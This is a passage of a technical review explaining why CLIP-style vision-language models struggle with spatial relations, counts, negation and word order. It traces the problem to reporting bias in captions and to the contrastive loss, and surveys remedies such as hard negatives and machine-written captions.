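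Kamath and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/32 whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It scored 4 points higher than the ordinary model on negation but lower on the other three tests, including 20 points lower on counting. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. That is plausible, but they did not count the keywords in the translated captions, and one model's low scores are indirect evidence of what those captions contain.

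The title of their paper is too strong when applied to chat models. Some chat models from 2024 were already nearly perfect on the spatial test, although their makers may have added data for this skill. Among newer models, larger ones also do much better on a related task. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), models saw sample pictures and chose between a picture with the same objects and one with the same relation between objects. The smallest Gemma 4 model chose the relation 26.3% of the time, and the 31-billion-parameter version always did. The test involves abstract relations rather than captions, so it does not show that larger models learned more from captions.

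### Asking for the missing information

People can supply the missing details if asked. Kamath and colleagues had annotators describe the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them based on those used to collect existing datasets. PixMo is part of Molmo's training data.

| Captions that contain | COCO instructions (%) | LLaVA-1.5 instructions (%) | PixMo instructions (%) | Request for all four (%) |
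|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal order | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Given the LLaVA and PixMo instructions, which include requests for counts and positions, annotators provided more of both but hardly any temporal information. Requiring only that captions be at least 50 words long made spatial relations and counts about twice as common, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or temporal order.

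Collecting enough new captions to train a model was too expensive, so the researchers used existing counting questions to test whether such data would help. They trained LLaVA-1.5 13B further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data. The benefit over ordinary data is small, about 19 of the 507 test pictures.

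### Why the loss seldom requires word order

The rarity of spatial relations cannot be the whole explanation, since even 0.1% of LAION-2B is about two million captions with a spatial relation. CLIP may learn little from them because it can usually find the right caption without using the relation.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, trace the problem to the contrastive loss. A *bag of words* is a text reduced to its words, without their order, so "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse" are identical.

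Suppose a picture of a horse eating grass is in a batch of 32,768 pairs. If one caption in a thousand mentions a horse, recognising the horse narrows the choice to about 33 captions and lowers this picture's part of the loss by log 1,000, or 6.9. The word "grass" may then single out the correct caption. Word order matters only if the batch also contains "grass eating a horse". In that case, a model that ignores order would give each version a probability of at most one half, so its loss would be at least log 2, or 0.69.

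Randomly chosen batches almost never contain such a pair. Even if one caption in ten million were the reversed version, it would appear in about 0.3% of batches, so ignoring word order would raise the average loss by only about 0.002. In this example, recognising the horse lowers the loss 3,000 times as much as understanding who eats what.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models can do well on standard tests without using word order. When they shuffled the words in captions, most models were only slightly worse at matching captions to pictures. They then built ARO, a benchmark in which the wrong caption contains the same words as the right one. CLIP chose the right caption for 63% of the questions about relations and 62% of those about attributes, compared with 50% for guessing.

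One remedy is to train with *hard negatives*, wrong captions or pictures that closely resemble the right ones. After further training with reordered captions and similar pictures in each batch, CLIP scored 81% on tests of relations and 71% on tests of attributes.

Part of this gain may be a new shortcut, because a model can reject "grass eating a horse" without seeing the picture. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a text-only model scored 86.2% on ARO's relation questions. A later benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses more natural wrong captions, and a text-only model does no better than guessing on it. The version of CLIP trained with hard negatives still scored about 75% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, compared with 62% for the original, so some of the improvement was real.

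Tschannen and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the loss matters separately from the captions. They trained one model contrastively and another to write captions, using the same billion image-text pairs and about the same computing power. The captioning model predicts each word from the picture and the words before it, so word order is part of its task. It scored 84.0% on the swapped captions, against 63.2% for the contrastive model. Web captions therefore contain information about relations that contrastive training leaves unused. The loss may not account for the whole gap, because the two models also use the picture differently. The captioner can draw on the vectors for all patches while it writes.

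### Is the information missing from the embeddings?

CLIP's encoders preserve some of the information that image-text matching does not use. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on generated scenes with two coloured objects. CLIP picked the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time, but linear probes identified the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy from the image embedding and 100% from the text embedding.

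High probe accuracy alone does not prove that an encoder represents which colour belongs to which object, because probes also reached 66% and 85% on encoders trained to ignore that pairing. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers multiplied CLIP's text embeddings by a trained matrix, leaving both encoders unchanged, and accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 95%. So the main problem was that the two encoders represented the pairing differently. The matrix slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

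Spatial relations may be a harder case. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how well a probe could recover the relation from CLIP's text encoder and from plain word counts. CLIP scored 0.07 and the word counts 0.36. If the text encoder has lost most of the difference between "under" and "on top of", a better match between the text and image encoders cannot restore it.

### Negation

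Web captions fail to teach negation because they rarely mention what is absent, and because a model can usually find the right caption without understanding "no". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on questions with four possible captions. On one set of photographs, it answered 82% correctly when the right caption named something present, but only 3% when the right caption described something as absent. CLIP gave phrases such as "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding.

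The researchers then trained CLIP further on different captions for the same collection of web images. A language model wrote the captions with negation, and an object detector checked that the objects they described as absent were not in the images. The search columns show how often the right photograph was among the top five results.

| Further training | Four-caption questions (%) | Search, ordinary captions (%) | Search, captions with negation (%) |
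|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| Original captions | 34.7 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
| Captions with negation | 47.3 | 58.5 | 57.8 |
| Captions with negation, plus a loss for choosing among four similar captions | 54.4 | 54.2 | 51.9 |

Training on captions that included negation, with the same contrastive loss, improved accuracy on the four-caption questions by almost 13 points over the original captions. The additional loss brought another 7 points but made image search worse. That version also used extra captions, so the 7 points are not due to the loss alone. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the problem with negation comes both from scarce data and from how models compare images and texts.

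Further training may not be the only way to improve how models handle negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found a direction associated with negation in CLIP's embedding space and used it to make CLIP respond to negation without retraining. They evaluated the results with chat models, which they consider reliable on simple yes/no questions about pictures. Chat models can still struggle with less simple wording. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 chat models on negated versions of existing questions, and accuracy fell substantially. Within model families, accuracy first fell as the models got larger, then rose.

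### How omission feeds shortcuts

If every training picture of a cow shows grass and has only the caption "a cow", the model can't learn from these pictures whether "cow" refers to the animal or the grass. An encoder that detects either one will match the pictures to their captions. Pictures of sheep on grass with the caption "a sheep" would help, because grass would no longer distinguish the two captions.

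Reporting bias can make the link between cows and grass stronger than it is in the pictures. Suppose, in a hypothetical set of 100 cow photos, 95 show cows on grass and five show them in unusual places, such as beaches or roads. People mention the grass in 10% of the captions for the first group and the unusual place in 80% of the captions for the second. That leaves about 86 captions for cows on grass and one for a cow elsewhere that don't mention the background. These captions most resemble the zero-shot label "a photo of a cow", and almost 99% of their photos show grass, compared with 95% of the full set. A real model also learns from the captions that do mention a place.

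Misra and colleagues tried to separate what is visible from what people mention. For a word such as "yellow", their network estimates the parts of this sum:

$$P(\text{mentioned}) = P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{present})\,P(\text{present}) + P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{absent})\,P(\text{absent})$$

An ordinary classifier trained on captions learns only how likely people are to mention something, so it gives "yellow" a low probability for a banana. A network that separately estimates whether something is present and whether people will mention it can classify the banana as yellow and still predict that nobody will say so. CLIP's loss doesn't separate the two and rewards only a match with what people wrote.

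Mentioning the background in captions does not necessarily solve the problem either. In the earlier experiment with coloured backgrounds, CLIP still relied on colour after training on captions that mentioned it. If cows almost always stand in meadows, a model can still use grass to find the caption "a cow in a meadow".

### Can machine-written captions fill the gaps?

*MetaCaptioner* (2025) reports that adding its detailed captions to a chat model's training data gave better results on several benchmarks than adding other machine-written captions. But a captioning model that learned from human texts may omit the same things people do. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models judge common but rarely mentioned events better than raw word counts would suggest, yet overestimate very rare ones.

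Captions can also include the right kind of detail but get it wrong. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data, with instructions to include counts and positions. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the texts, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% contained a real count of something visible. In the human-written COCO captions, the figures were 10.8% and 10.4%. Many of the errors in the GPT-4 texts were wrong positions, such as "left of" for something on the right, or wrong counts, which make the texts a poor source for teaching another model to count.

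Repetitive wording is another risk. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), machine-written captions improved search but lowered accuracy in classifying videos. The developers suspected repeated phrases and removed them by having a language model rewrite the captions. *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) also treats varied captions as essential for contrastive training. *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) trained captioning models on generated images and found that replacing the original text entirely can do harm, and that correcting specific mismatches between text and image worked better.

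More detailed captions also leave the contrastive loss unchanged. If "a horse eating grass" already singles out a picture, adding "to the left of a fence" does little to make the model learn what "left" means. Machine-written wrong captions can make such details matter, but a model may be able to identify them from their wording alone. *HNC* (2026) tested for this with a language model that saw only the captions. The language model reached about 66% accuracy when the rules for choosing plausible replacement words were loose.
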